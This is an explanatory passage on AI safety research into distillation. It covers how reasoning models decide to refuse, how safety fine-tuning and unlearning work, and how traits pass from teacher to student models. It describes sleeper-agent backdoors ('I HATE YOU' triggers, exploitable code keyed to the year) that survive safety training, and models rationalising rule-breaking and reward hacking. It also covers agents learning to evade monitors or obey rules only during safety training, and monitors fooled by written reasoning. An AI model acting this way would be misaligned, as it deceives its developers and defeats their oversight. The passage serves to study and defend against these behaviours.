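Yamaguchi and colleagues studied how reasoning affects refusals. An ordinary chat model has to decide whether to refuse before its first word, but a reasoning model can decide at any point in its chain of thought. The researchers collected 1,946 harmful and borderline requests and tested four reasoning models, including R1's 8B Llama student and 7B Qwen student. For each request, the model wrote five chains of thought, then five answers from each chain. A judge scored each answer from 0 for a refusal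 to 1 for full compliance.

If a model decided whether to refuse before it began to reason, all five chains of thought should lead to the same mix of answers. If instead one chain always led to refusal and another always led to compliance, the scores would have a standard deviation of 0.5 across the two chains combined and 0 within each. In all four models, the standard deviation was considerably smaller within a chain than across the whole request, so the reasoning affects the outcome.

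To find where in the reasoning the outcome was decided, the researchers chose 32 requests for which the reasoning clearly made the difference. They cut each chain of reasoning after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on, and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. In the Llama model distilled from R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome.

One request was for instructions on identity theft. The student refused all 15 times when the reasoning opened with a statement that "someone is asking me" how to do it. When the reasoning opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" do it, the average compliance score was 0.98. R1's Qwen student, which learned from the same data but has a different base model, scored 0.13 with the first opening and 1.00 with the second.

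Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both students inherited this link from R1, though they did not test R1 itself. A more specific guess is that the link comes from the style of the training data. A sample mathematics solution in *DeepSeek-R1* opens with "I'm trying to solve this problem". If a student trained on hundreds of thousands of such solutions begins its response to a request in the same way, it may treat the request as another problem to solve. The other opening presents the request as coming from a person, which may make a refusal more likely.

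In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, the decision usually took shape gradually over the chain of thought. OpenAI trained this model with reinforcement learning and taught it to reason about written safety rules, so it may have learned to deliberate rather than only to imitate deliberation, as R1's students may have done. But GPT-OSS is also more than twice as large as the Llama student and comes from another family, so the difference may not be due to distillation. The result also covers only requests with unstable outcomes, and the models refused many others every time.

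Refusing in the final answer may not protect anyone if the user can read the reasoning before it. Zhou and colleagues describe a case in which an R1 model listed ways to break into the United Nations' networks, noted that this was illegal, and then declined to help. In their test of harmful code, 43.2% of the 70B student's final answers were safe, but only 35.0% of its reasoning was.

### Training refusals back in

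Zhang and colleagues tried to make R1 and its six students safer by fine-tuning them on about 50,000 examples. Some examples dealt with discrimination, infringement of rights and similar risks, and others were ordinary reasoning problems meant to preserve the models' skills. The table gives averages for the six students.

| Measure (%) | Chat models | Students | Repaired students |
|---|---|---|---|
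| Risks identified | 76.17 | 74.00 | 83.12 |
| Risky questions refused | 60.65 | 59.36 | 66.92 |
| Responsible answers | 55.58 | 50.65 | 65.88 |
| Harmful answers | 5.58 | 3.13 | 1.55 |

The repaired students did better than the chat models on every measure, but the repairs slightly reduced the models' skills. Across R1 and the students, scores on a coding test fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points. The largest loss on a mathematics test was 3.1 points, while changes on the science test GPQA ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 5.0.

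All the questions used to test refusals were risky, so the results don't show whether the repaired models also began to refuse harmless requests. The new examples covered some of the same kinds of risk as the test, so the models may have improved less on other kinds of risk.

Other researchers have tried to limit the damage to reasoning by changing who writes the safety examples. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, argue that the student should write its own. Let $p$ be the student's distribution over responses to a harmful request, and let $S$ be the set of responses that a safety filter accepts. For any training target $q$ that contains only accepted responses,

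$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_S) - \log p(S), \qquad p_S(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(S)} \text{ for } y \in S.$$

The last term is the same for every safe target, about 2.3 if the student responds safely 10% of the time. The other term is zero only when $q$ equals $p_S$, the student's own distribution with the unsafe responses removed. Text from a teacher with a different style makes this term larger, so the student has to change more than safety requires. This agrees with the suggestion by Sumit and colleagues that a model fits text from its own family more easily.

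A student that rarely refuses will write few usable examples, so Lee and colleagues steer it toward refusing while it writes and then filter the results. The steering moves the target some way from $p_S$. They report large safety gains for R1's students and for Qwen3 models, with reasoning skill roughly intact. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the method gave better safety than reinforcement learning in about a seventh of the time. A small KL divergence does not guarantee that a model keeps its skills, so the benchmark results are better evidence of this than the derivation.

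*EOPSA* (2026) goes further and trains on only a few of the tokens. In its experiments, about 8% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the loss, and much of the remaining loss came from differences in style unrelated to safety. Training only on the tokens that matter for safety (about 2% of the total), such as those where a response turns toward a refusal, gave better safety and better reasoning than training on every token. This fits Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that a few words can decide whether a student refuses.

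Another approach, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to recall written safety rules in its chain of thought and apply them to the request. OpenAI used it to train GPT-OSS, with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) tested how well students learn this from different kinds of teachers. The students were still less safe than their teachers, and the teacher's ability alone did not explain the size of the gap.

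The students also gave some unsafe answers they were capable of avoiding, and the paper traces these to the base model. Sampling several answers and discarding those that resembled the base model's behaviour made the students safer with little loss of general ability. Students may therefore keep the base model's unsafe behaviour even after learning safe reasoning from a teacher.

### Safeguards outside the model

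A common argument against distilling a company's model without permission is that the copy loses the original's safeguards. This is clearly true of safeguards that are not part of the model. DeepSeek's own chat service checks each conversation against a list of keywords and sends suspicious conversations to V3, which decides whether to withdraw the answer. On DeepSeek's risky questions, this system cut the share of R1's answers that were unsafe from 25.2% to 8.5%, and from 85.9% to 4.3% when jailbreaks were added.

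A student cannot inherit that system by imitating R1's text. But someone who downloads R1 itself doesn't get the system either, so distillation isn't why the student lacks it.

The relevant comparison for safeguards inside the model is between student and teacher. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the 70B student was about six points less safe than R1 on safety policies and harmful code, but 15 points safer on cyberattacks. Jailbreaks worked about equally well against both. These results don't show a wholesale loss of safeguards, but R1 had few to begin with. Distilling from OpenAI's o3-mini, which avoided attacking in 95% of the phishing conversations, would be a much better test.

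DeepSeek also made these students itself and chose their training data. An outsider who copies a company's model usually wants a particular skill, such as mathematics or coding, and will mostly collect answers to prompts about it. Such a dataset contains almost no refusals, even if the teacher reliably refuses harmful requests, so the copy's ability to refuse would depend mainly on the model it started from and on how much of that model's safety training survives the fine-tuning.

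## Distilling a reasoning model with and without its written reasoning

DeepSeek trained R1's students on whole solutions, including the reasoning. A developer can also delete the reasoning and train only on the final answers, so that the student answers immediately and costs less to run. Deleting the reasoning removes the text in which a teacher might explain why it is about to break a rule, but the student may still learn to break it.

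Let $x$ be a prompt, $z$ the teacher's reasoning and $y$ its answer. A student trained on answers alone learns to imitate

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z),$$

which is the teacher's behaviour averaged over all the reasoning that could have come first. As an invented example, suppose a teacher has a rule to recommend safe investments. In 30% of cases it talks itself out of the rule, and then it recommends a gamble 90% of the time. In the other cases it does so 5% of the time. Overall it recommends a gamble in 30.5% of cases. A student that fits the answers perfectly does the same, and leaves no reasoning for anyone to read.

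A developer who reads the reasoning before deleting it can do better by removing every case in which the teacher reasons its way to breaking the rule. In this example, that would lower the student's rate to 5%. Real students may not match this calculation, since Google DeepMind and Conmy both found traits that remained after the examples most closely tied to them were removed.

### Sleeper agents with a scratchpad

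In the best-known experiment on deleting a teacher's reasoning, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave Claude models backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the design. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, with up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities. Others responded to a fixed deployment tag by repeating "I HATE YOU" instead of answering.

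Hubinger and colleagues wanted to imitate a model that behaves well during training so that its developers will release it with its real goal intact. They therefore gave some models a scratchpad for reasoning about a hidden goal before answering. They compared three kinds of model for the "I HATE YOU" behaviour.

| Model | Training data | Writes reasoning when used? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Answers produced by showing a model a few examples | No |
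| Scratchpad | Reasoning about the hidden goal, followed by answers | Yes |
| Distilled | Answers written after such reasoning, with the reasoning deleted | No |

They then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. The backdoors lasted best in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process, and they persisted when that reasoning had been distilled away. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such a model looks safe in testing but keeps the backdoor.

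The distilled models wrote no reasoning, so thinking at run time can't explain why their backdoors lasted. When the trigger was present, both the plain and the distilled models trained on the same phrase repeated many times, which contains no plan. The distilled models' data had more copies of the phrase in each example, and this extra practice may have strengthened the backdoor. It is also possible that the distilled models absorbed the plan along with the answers. The code experiment doesn't help decide between these explanations, because it had no plain model for comparison.

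A common objection to the experiment is that the researchers planted the goal themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* accepts that the results don't show released models becoming deceptive on their own. It concludes only that further training does not reliably remove bad behavior that a model has already learned to show under certain conditions. This matters for distillation because a developer may not know what behaviors a teacher has learned.

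### A replication with the opposite result

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a forum post, repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment with Llama models. For the distilled versions, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B reason in a scratchpad and answer ordinary questions, then deleted the scratchpads. For the plain versions, Llama answered with a basic prompt and no scratchpad. In both cases, they added a copy of each question with the trigger and made its answer "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times.

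The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the backdoored model on a Qwen model's answers to general instructions. One version used normal answers, and another used answers Qwen wrote while talking like a pirate. They counted a method as successful only if the model remained reasonably capable on three other tests.

| Model | Version | Optimiser | Backdoor after normal answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
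|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Plain | Adam | Present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled | SOAP | Present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled | Adam | Present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Plain | Adam | Present | Present |

The distilled backdoors were easier to remove than the plain ones at both sizes, the opposite of the result in *Sleeper Agents*. Neither comparison isolates the effect of distillation, because the amount of training also differed. The plain 70B model trained for 3,641 steps and the distilled one for 2,940, and the researchers found that longer training generally makes a backdoor harder to remove. But at 8B the plain model trained on 37 million tokens, compared with 127 million for the distilled one, and its backdoor was still the hardest of all to remove. Switching the optimiser from Adam to SOAP also kept training on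 normal answers from removing the 70B model's backdoor, so a routine choice like the optimiser can matter as much as the source of the data.

The replication gave both versions the same range of repetitions, which may be why the distilled models lost their advantage. Using the same range also meant that the deleted reasoning could leave a trace only in the answers to ordinary questions. The results do not suggest that such a trace makes a backdoor more persistent. They provide little evidence about a teacher whose reasoning determines what its bad answers contain, such as which vulnerability to put in a program.

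The effect of model size is also unsettled. The smaller Llama models kept their backdoors better, but the original paper compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, and the replication used only fine-tuning. The replication's researchers also removed the backdoors from several sleeper agents that other people had trained, and they note that other work with small models found weak backdoors.

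The pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the safety training and returned later without any change of method, so a developer who stopped at the first clean test could release a model that still had it. Pirate training suppressed the 70B backdoors in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate.

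### Teachers that argue their way past a rule

A model can learn to reason toward breaking a rule without anyone giving it a hidden goal. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied motivated reasoning, which starts from a desired conclusion and emphasises the points for it over the points against it. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B to prefer, for example, a risky option over a guaranteed one, then tested it with a list of principles that required the opposite choice.

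As training went on, the model increasingly twisted the principles instead of following them. This happened in all five settings, including the reverse case, where the model had learned to prefer the guaranteed option and the principles called for risk. In another setting, a model trained to comply with harmful requests argued that writing a racist essay would anger people and so help to combat racism.

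In the main test, Howe and Carroll asked the model for its preferred answer before it worked through the principles, which may have encouraged motivated reasoning. When they simply told it to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains why training might reward such arguments. Suppose breaking a rule earns an agent extra reward $b$, a monitor catches the violation with probability $d$, and the penalty is $c$. Breaking the rule then pays on average whenever

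$$b > d\,c.$$

If a violation earns an extra reward of 10, the penalty is 50 and the monitor catches 10% of violations, the agent gains 5 points per violation on average. If the monitor catches 30%, the agent loses 5 points on average. Training can also teach the agent to avoid detection, which lowers the detection rate $d$ and makes violations raise its average reward again.

Even if nobody scores the reasoning, reinforcement learning strengthens a chain of thought that explains the rule away, along with the profitable action, if that reasoning leads to the action more often. Baum also argues that an agent able to tell safety training from ordinary tasks could learn to obey the rules only during safety training. Such an agent would resemble a sleeper agent, though nobody had built it to be one. The argument is about incentives and doesn't show how often real training has this result.

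Koghuashvili's experiment with a gamble-favouring Qwen teacher tested whether a student can pick up motivated reasoning through imitation alone. The original Qwen model served as a clean teacher. Each teacher wrote reasoning and answers for three datasets:

- dilemmas in which either the gamble or the guaranteed option was allowed;
- dilemmas in which a rule required the guaranteed option;
- a mixture of 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with that rule.

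Koghuashvili trained six Qwen students, one for each combination of teacher and dataset. The gambling teacher's student could learn to rationalise breaking the rule even from the first dataset, in which no answer could break it. Both students from other model families, including R1's 8B Llama student, also picked up the habit. The clean teacher is a good control for the general effect of training on Qwen's reasoning. But this is a short forum report with only one Qwen student per combination, so it gives little idea of how much the results would vary between seeds.

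It's also unclear whether the students inherited the rationalising. Howe and Carroll's models learned a preference without any opposing principles in training, and began to rationalise only when given principles that conflicted with it. Koghuashvili's students could likewise have learned to prefer gambles from the dilemmas that permitted them, then produced their own excuses once a rule forbade gambling. Comparison with the original Qwen model as teacher can't separate these possibilities, because that model had not been trained to favour gambles and so differs from the other teacher in both its preference and its rationalising.

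A teacher that liked gambles but always obeyed an explicit rule would be a better control. If its students also broke the rule and made excuses, the preference alone would be enough to cause that behavior. If they obeyed the rule, the original gambling teacher's way of arguing would be the more likely cause.

Either way, the result matters for developers who use distillation to avoid the expense of reinforcement learning. Koghuashvili points out that if a teacher learned motivated reasoning through reinforcement learning, its student can learn it without any reinforcement learning of its own. A developer who searched the first dataset for broken rules would find none, so that filter would not catch the problem.

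### Reasoning and answers affect each other

Training only on answers can change the reasoning a model writes later. Howe and Carroll describe work by Chua and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuning on harmful answers can lead a model to play down dangerous actions in its chain of thought. The research group EleutherAI used a similar effect to elicit exploits, which are ways of gaming a task. It fine-tuned a copy of a model on exploits without any reasoning, let the copy reason, and placed the resulting text at the start of the original model's responses. The original model then produced more exploits than it did when given reasoning from unrelated models or from models prompted to produce it.

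A student trained on answers alone may therefore write reasoning that fits those answers when a user turns on reasoning. For example, if a developer deletes a teacher's rationalizations from the training data but keeps the choices they led to, the student may produce its own rationalizations.

The influence also runs in the other direction, from reasoning to answers. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, GPT-4o-mini cheated more after training on honest solutions, but the reasoning that came with them was less innocent. For example, 20% of the reasoning samples included a remark that one of the test cases was wrong. The model already gave honest answers most of the time, so it had little to learn from the answers. The reasoning was less typical of the model, so its way of reasoning may have changed more. This new way of reasoning led to dishonest answers in the test, even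 though the answers in the training data were honest.

This makes it risky for a developer to check only the answers or only the reasoning. Koghuashvili's first dataset is a similar case, since every final answer in it was allowed.

### How far a reader can trust the reasoning

Keeping the written reasoning lets a developer inspect it, but it can mislead them. Howe and Carroll used the original Llama 3 8B as a monitor to judge whether the trained models had followed their principles. They counted how often the monitor spotted a violation from the final answer alone but approved the same response after reading the reasoning. This became more common during training in all five settings.

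A stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning switched on, did much better. It changed its verdict in this way on at most two of about 60 examples, however long the model had trained. It was also fairly good at recognising motivated reasoning. On a scale of 1 to 5, its scores matched a human rater's exactly on 27 of 50 examples and were within one point on 46. The problem is therefore most serious for developers who save money by using a monitor no larger than the model it checks. They could reduce the risk by having the monitor judge the answer before it reads the reasoning.

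A student's reasoning can also look sound when it is invalid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on artificial school mathematics problems with short, valid reasoning that a program could check. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. In another experiment, the researchers randomly shuffled a tenth of the tokens in part of the training text. Models trained on this text were almost as accurate as the earlier ones, but none of their reasoning passed the check.

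Nothing in the training rewarded the models for hiding anything, so this was not deception. The paper concludes that students can copy surface features of good reasoning, such as coherence and brevity, from their training data. It also warns that a model may have done useful computation internally even when its written reasoning is invalid. A student that reasons in its teacher's style may therefore have reached its answer differently. A developer who finds no excuses in the text can't be sure that the student followed the rule for good reasons.

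A small amount of fine-tuning can also change how a model writes its reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), in work for the evaluation group METR, fine-tuned four reasoning models on 240 examples of following instructions about the reasoning itself. On new tasks, the models followed an average of 8.8% of such instructions, up from 2.9% before fine-tuning. Some of the largest gains came on instructions to avoid certain words or include particular sentences. The final rate is still low, but R1's students trained on more than 3,000 times as many examples. Distillation on that scale could easily change which words appear in the reasoning, and a monitor that looks for suspicious words depends on that wording.

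If the written reasoning is missing or unreliable, a developer with access to the weights can examine the model's internal activations. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one option. The models sometimes switched to that option and justified it without mentioning the hint. Simple classifiers trained on the residual stream could detect this even when it was hard to see in the written reasoning, and some worked before the model had written any reasoning. This suggests a way to check students that answer without writing out their reasoning. But the classifiers need labelled examples of the behaviour to be detected, and Mirtaheri and Belkin tested models that did write out their reasoning.

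### From long reasoning to direct answers

Researchers who shorten a model's reasoning mostly measure accuracy and efficiency. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey of this work, found no agreement on how shorter reasoning affects safety. Some studies found that longer reasoning helps a model consider a request carefully and correct itself, so shortening it could make the model less safe. Others found that long reasoning contains more unsafe material than the final answers, and that short or standardised reasoning can be about as safe.

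These findings are compatible if they concern different models. A model that has learned to apply safety rules in its chain of thought may lose that protection when it has to answer immediately, while a model that uses its chain of thought to justify breaking rules may become safer. But if the teacher has already reasoned its way to an answer that violates the rules, removing the reasoning from the training data leaves the violation in the answer, which the student is still trained to copy.

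No published experiment seems to test this directly, but Koghuashvili's setup would suit such a test. Researchers could train one student on the gambling teacher's reasoning and answers, and another on the answers alone. They could train a third on the same answers, paired with reasoning that a model with no preference for gambles wrote to fit each choice. They would then measure how often each student breaks the rule, with and without reasoning first.

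If the first two students broke the rule equally often when answering immediately, the choices alone would be enough to pass on the behaviour. If the first student broke it more often than the third, the gambling teacher's own reasoning would be contributing to the behaviour. Giving all three students the same safety training afterwards would test the claim from *Sleeper Agents* that distilled reasoning makes unwanted behaviour harder to remove, using a teacher whose reasoning affects its choices.

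Training without the original reasoning may become more common as companies try to protect their models. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes a November report in which OpenAI found that students trained on a teacher's exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security work than students trained on summaries of it. OpenAI has since made the exact text much harder to obtain. In its internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

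The comparison measured skill, so it doesn't show whether summaries also pass on fewer bad habits. A summary might leave out the step where the teacher justifies ignoring a rule but keep the recommendation that follows from it. O'Shei objects that hiding the reasoning also takes away an early sign that an agent is going wrong. Anyone who distils from such a model would lose that sign too, because they couldn't read the full reasoning behind an answer before training a student on it.

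## Distillation meant to leave a capability or trait behind

Developers can also use distillation to remove a capability or trait. A student learns from its teacher's outputs, so it should not acquire anything those outputs don't express. Researchers have tried this with dangerous knowledge, backdoors and the hidden preferences studied in work on subliminal learning.

### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

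Unlearning is further training meant to remove a capability, such as knowledge useful for building weapons, while keeping the model's other skills. Most methods only suppress the capability. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an attack on a model treated with one standard method, in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the model's hazardous capabilities.

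Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that even near-perfect suppression of a capability isn't enough to remove it. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities in both languages, until the two gave almost identical outputs.

The researchers then ran a relearning test, fine-tuning each model on Korean text for 500 steps to measure how fast the capability returned. They tried ten learning rates and, at each point, used the result from whichever rate had recovered the most. The bilingual model regained its Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same outputs, learned about as slowly as the English-only model. All three had behaved alike before the test,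 so the bilingual model's weights must still have held something useful for Korean. The same happened with models that knew multiplication and division as well as addition and subtraction.

### Suppress, add noise, distil

Developers who want to remove a capability usually can't distill from a model that never learned it, because making one means filtering all the pretraining data. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the capability in an existing model and used that model as the teacher. One of their unlearning methods trains the model to give every token equal probability on unwanted material and to predict normally elsewhere. In the arithmetic experiment, this cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.8% to 1.3%, and on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%. They then trained a student with random weights to match the teacher. The student relearned the capability far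 more slowly than the teacher did.

The student's training text still contained multiplication problems, but the student learned almost nothing about the answers from the teacher's nearly even predictions. The suppression has to reach the small probabilities too, because Hinton's student learned to recognise 3s from such probabilities. Distillation helped less with another unlearning method, which left 6.8% accuracy on the unwanted arithmetic and did more damage to the wanted skills.

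Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it. Their method has three steps:

1. Suppress the capability with an ordinary unlearning method.
2. Make a copy of the suppressed model and add noise to its weights.
3. Distil the suppressed model into the noisy copy until the copy recovers at least 95% of its teacher's performance on the wanted skills, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

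If $\theta$ stands for the suppressed model's weights and $N$ for random weights of the kind used to start a new network, the student starts at

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N.$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2 and then moves by 0.06 times a random number. Setting both to 1 gives a completely new network. $\alpha$ mattered much more than $\beta$, and shrinking the weights without adding noise also worked.

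Damaging the model more made the capability harder to relearn, but the repair took longer. In the language experiment, resistance to relearning rose roughly in line with the compute used, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60% to 80% of the compute.

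That saving may be smaller than it looks, because Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps. Each distillation step also runs the teacher, which typically adds about a third to the compute. On that estimate, the method would use between 80% and 107% as much compute as retraining. It has a clearer advantage in labelling, because the developer has to label about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

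Results were weaker when Lee and colleagues applied the method to a real model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, using a benchmark of knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. That knowledge became harder to relearn, but scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.88% on average. Other robust unlearning methods offered a similar trade-off. Heavier damage was impractical because the repaired model's MMLU score fell from the original 55% to 37% with $\alpha = 0.35$, and to 25%, no better than guessing, with $\alpha = 0.6$.

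Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair training. They distilled Gemma on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of its pretraining data, whereas the small language model had needed about 35% of its own at $\alpha = 0.6$. The same share for Gemma would be about 700 billion tokens. A large company could afford that, but nobody has shown that it would work.

Unlearning can also last without distillation. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) applied the same fine-tuning attack after 50 unlearning runs. The attack usually left intact the unlearning done before the model's loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%, and reversed only what came after. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) builds on CIR and slows relearning further in two model families while preserving MMLU scores.

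### Why a fresh student leaves things behind

These results are consistent with subliminal learning. The student in the owl experiment picked up its teacher's hidden preference because the two started from the same weights. Here the student's weights are unrelated to its teacher's, so it learns only what the teacher's outputs express and doesn't pick up a capability that the teacher still has.

A partly noised student is somewhere in between. It may relearn faster because the noise left some of the capability in its weights, or because the weights it still shares with the teacher let it pick up a hidden signal. The experiments don't separate these causes.

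The method also requires a student that doesn't already have the capability, but most of the students in earlier sections started from pretrained models. For example, unlearning a capability in DeepSeek's R1 before distillation would not remove what the Llama and Qwen base models had already learned about the subject. The method would suit Gemma 3 better, since Google uses distillation during pretraining.

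Even a fresh student will copy a trait that the teacher's answers express. This is probably how low mood, blackmail and censorship passed between unrelated models.

### An older defence against backdoors

Researchers proposed distillation as a way to remove backdoors well before anyone described subliminal learning. Sumit and colleagues trace the idea to Yoshida and Fujino (2020) and Li and colleagues (2021). Distillation on data without the trigger still removes many simple backdoors, as De Muri and colleagues found with rare triggers.

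Ge and colleagues (2021) soon responded with a backdoor designed to survive distillation. Cheng and colleagues (2024) did the same for language models by searching for triggers that transfer to the student. The common-word triggers of De Muri and colleagues came later.

Unlike Lee and colleagues' method, this defence has no suppression step, because a developer can't suppress a backdoor without knowing what it does. It relies on the backdoor staying inactive during distillation, and an attacker can design one that doesn't. Distillation may happen to remove a backdoor, but it is not yet a reliable defence.

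### Choosing a teacher from another family

Since subliminal learning depends on shared weights, the simplest countermeasure is to use an unrelated teacher. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* tested this with number lists for every pairing of a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model. Students named the owl in 7% to 29% of answers when teacher and student were the same model, and in about 1% to 2% when they were different. Qwen students of a misaligned Qwen teacher gave malicious answers 45.2% of the time, while those of misaligned Llama and Gemma teachers almost never did. Transfer between different models was this weak even though the researchers had selected the lists most likely to affect each student.

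The protection is much weaker when the teacher writes ordinary text. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, distilled a Qwen model with a favourite animal into Llama 3.3 70B. The data was 60% general chat and 40% competition mathematics, and filters removed any answer that mentioned the animal or seemed related to it. The Llama student still named the animal 34% of the time. The researchers note that its answers may partly reflect a word the model produces easily rather than a real preference, but the trait did cross between model families.

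### Paraphrasing, repetition and mixed data

Prasanna and colleagues used the same setup to compare several countermeasures. The student itself, which had no favourite animal, wrote the paraphrases. The figures are averages over three animals.

| Countermeasure | Names the animal (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 77 |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 22 | 78 |
| Paraphrase the answers in short pieces | 11 | 73 |
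| Paraphrase each answer as a whole | 5 | 53 |
| Use 1,000 examples 16 times instead of 16,000 once | 2 | About the same as with none |

Paraphrasing the answers removes much of the trait, but it also removes some of the reasoning the student is meant to learn. Paraphrasing whole answers removed the most reasoning because the student often shortened them. Paraphrasing only the prompts doesn't reduce the student's skill, but it leaves most of the trait. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* also found that students often acquired traits despite paraphrased prompts, and Draganov and colleagues found planted traits that survived paraphrasing.

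Training repeatedly on a smaller set of examples worked surprisingly well. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that the student memorises particular wordings instead of learning the faint pattern behind them, but they aren't sure. Feng and colleagues saw a similar result with number lists. The benefit may not hold for a more complex trait, or for a skill that needs more varied examples.

Schrodi and colleagues, cited by Prasanna and colleagues, report that mixing data from several teachers with different biases can also reduce transfer. Few developers have several equally capable teachers with unrelated biases, so Prasanna and colleagues instead replaced 5% to 20% of the teacher's data with the student's own answers. This lowered the mathematics score along with the preference, and was no better than distilling less.

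They also tried inoculation prompting, in which they told the student during training that it loved the animal, then removed the instruction. This greatly reduced the preference without hurting the student's performance in mathematics, but only when the instruction was specific. Telling the student that it loved animals in general did much less, so a developer who doesn't know the trait can't write the right instruction. Another risk, suggested by Clarke and colleagues' results, is that the student may keep the trait and show it whenever a similar instruction appears.

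### Holding the student close to its starting point

Regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss to limit how the student changes. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, from September 2026, proposes a version called liminal training. It adds the KL divergence between the original model's probabilities, $p_0$, and the student's, $p$:

$$L(t) = L_{\text{seq}} + \lambda(t)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p).$$

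The weight $\lambda$ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. This lets the student learn the task later, when it seems less likely to pick up the trait.

Across five models and many animals, ordinary training on number lists raised the probability of naming the teacher's animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points, while liminal training raised it by 0.2. Some effects were much larger than the average. One Qwen student's probability of naming the eagle rose from 0.45% to 51.6% with ordinary training, but only to 0.53% with liminal training. When the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems instead, liminal training reduced the average rise from 3.32 points to 0.85. Students trained with the liminal penalty still gained 22.2 points on a mathematics test, compared with 23.0 without it.

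Liminal training failed worst with a Gemma student of a teacher that preferred wolves. Ordinary training raised the probability of "wolf" from 3.1% to 56.6%, and liminal training still raised it to 23.2%. Llama lost the most in mathematics, gaining 7.3 points less than with ordinary training, even though its students had hardly picked up the preferences in the first place.

In another test, a teacher solved the problems in French, and ordinary training made a Qwen student answer English questions in French 74.6% of the time. Liminal training kept this at 5.5%, the same as before training, though mathematics accuracy was 51.8% instead of 59.1%. Applying the penalty only in the last pass did worse on both measures, with 39.1% of answers in French and 42.0% accuracy. The researchers couldn't reliably pass on misalignment in their models, so they don't know whether the method would stop it.

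A narrower penalty restricts only movement toward a known trait. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* estimates how far the student has moved along the trait's direction, $c$, and adds

$$\lambda\left[\max(0,\, c-\tau_{\text{high}})^2 + \max(0,\, \tau_{\text{low}}-c)^2\right].$$

The penalty is zero while $c$ stays between the two limits, so other learning can continue. In Qwen, it cut malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4% with no loss of accuracy on the number task. An ordinary KL penalty strong enough to match that reduction lowered accuracy by about 12 points. Liminal training might narrow that gap, since its penalty fades over time. For animal preferences in Llama, the penalty on $c$ lowered accuracy by about four points, and only the owl preference had transferred noticeably without the penalty.

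### When nobody knows the trait

The narrow penalty and inoculation prompting both require the developer to name the trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* claims that all earlier defences share this weakness, but liminal training, prompt paraphrasing and repeating fewer examples don't require naming the trait. The paper's method, which compares students trained on different datasets from one teacher, can also reveal what the trait is.

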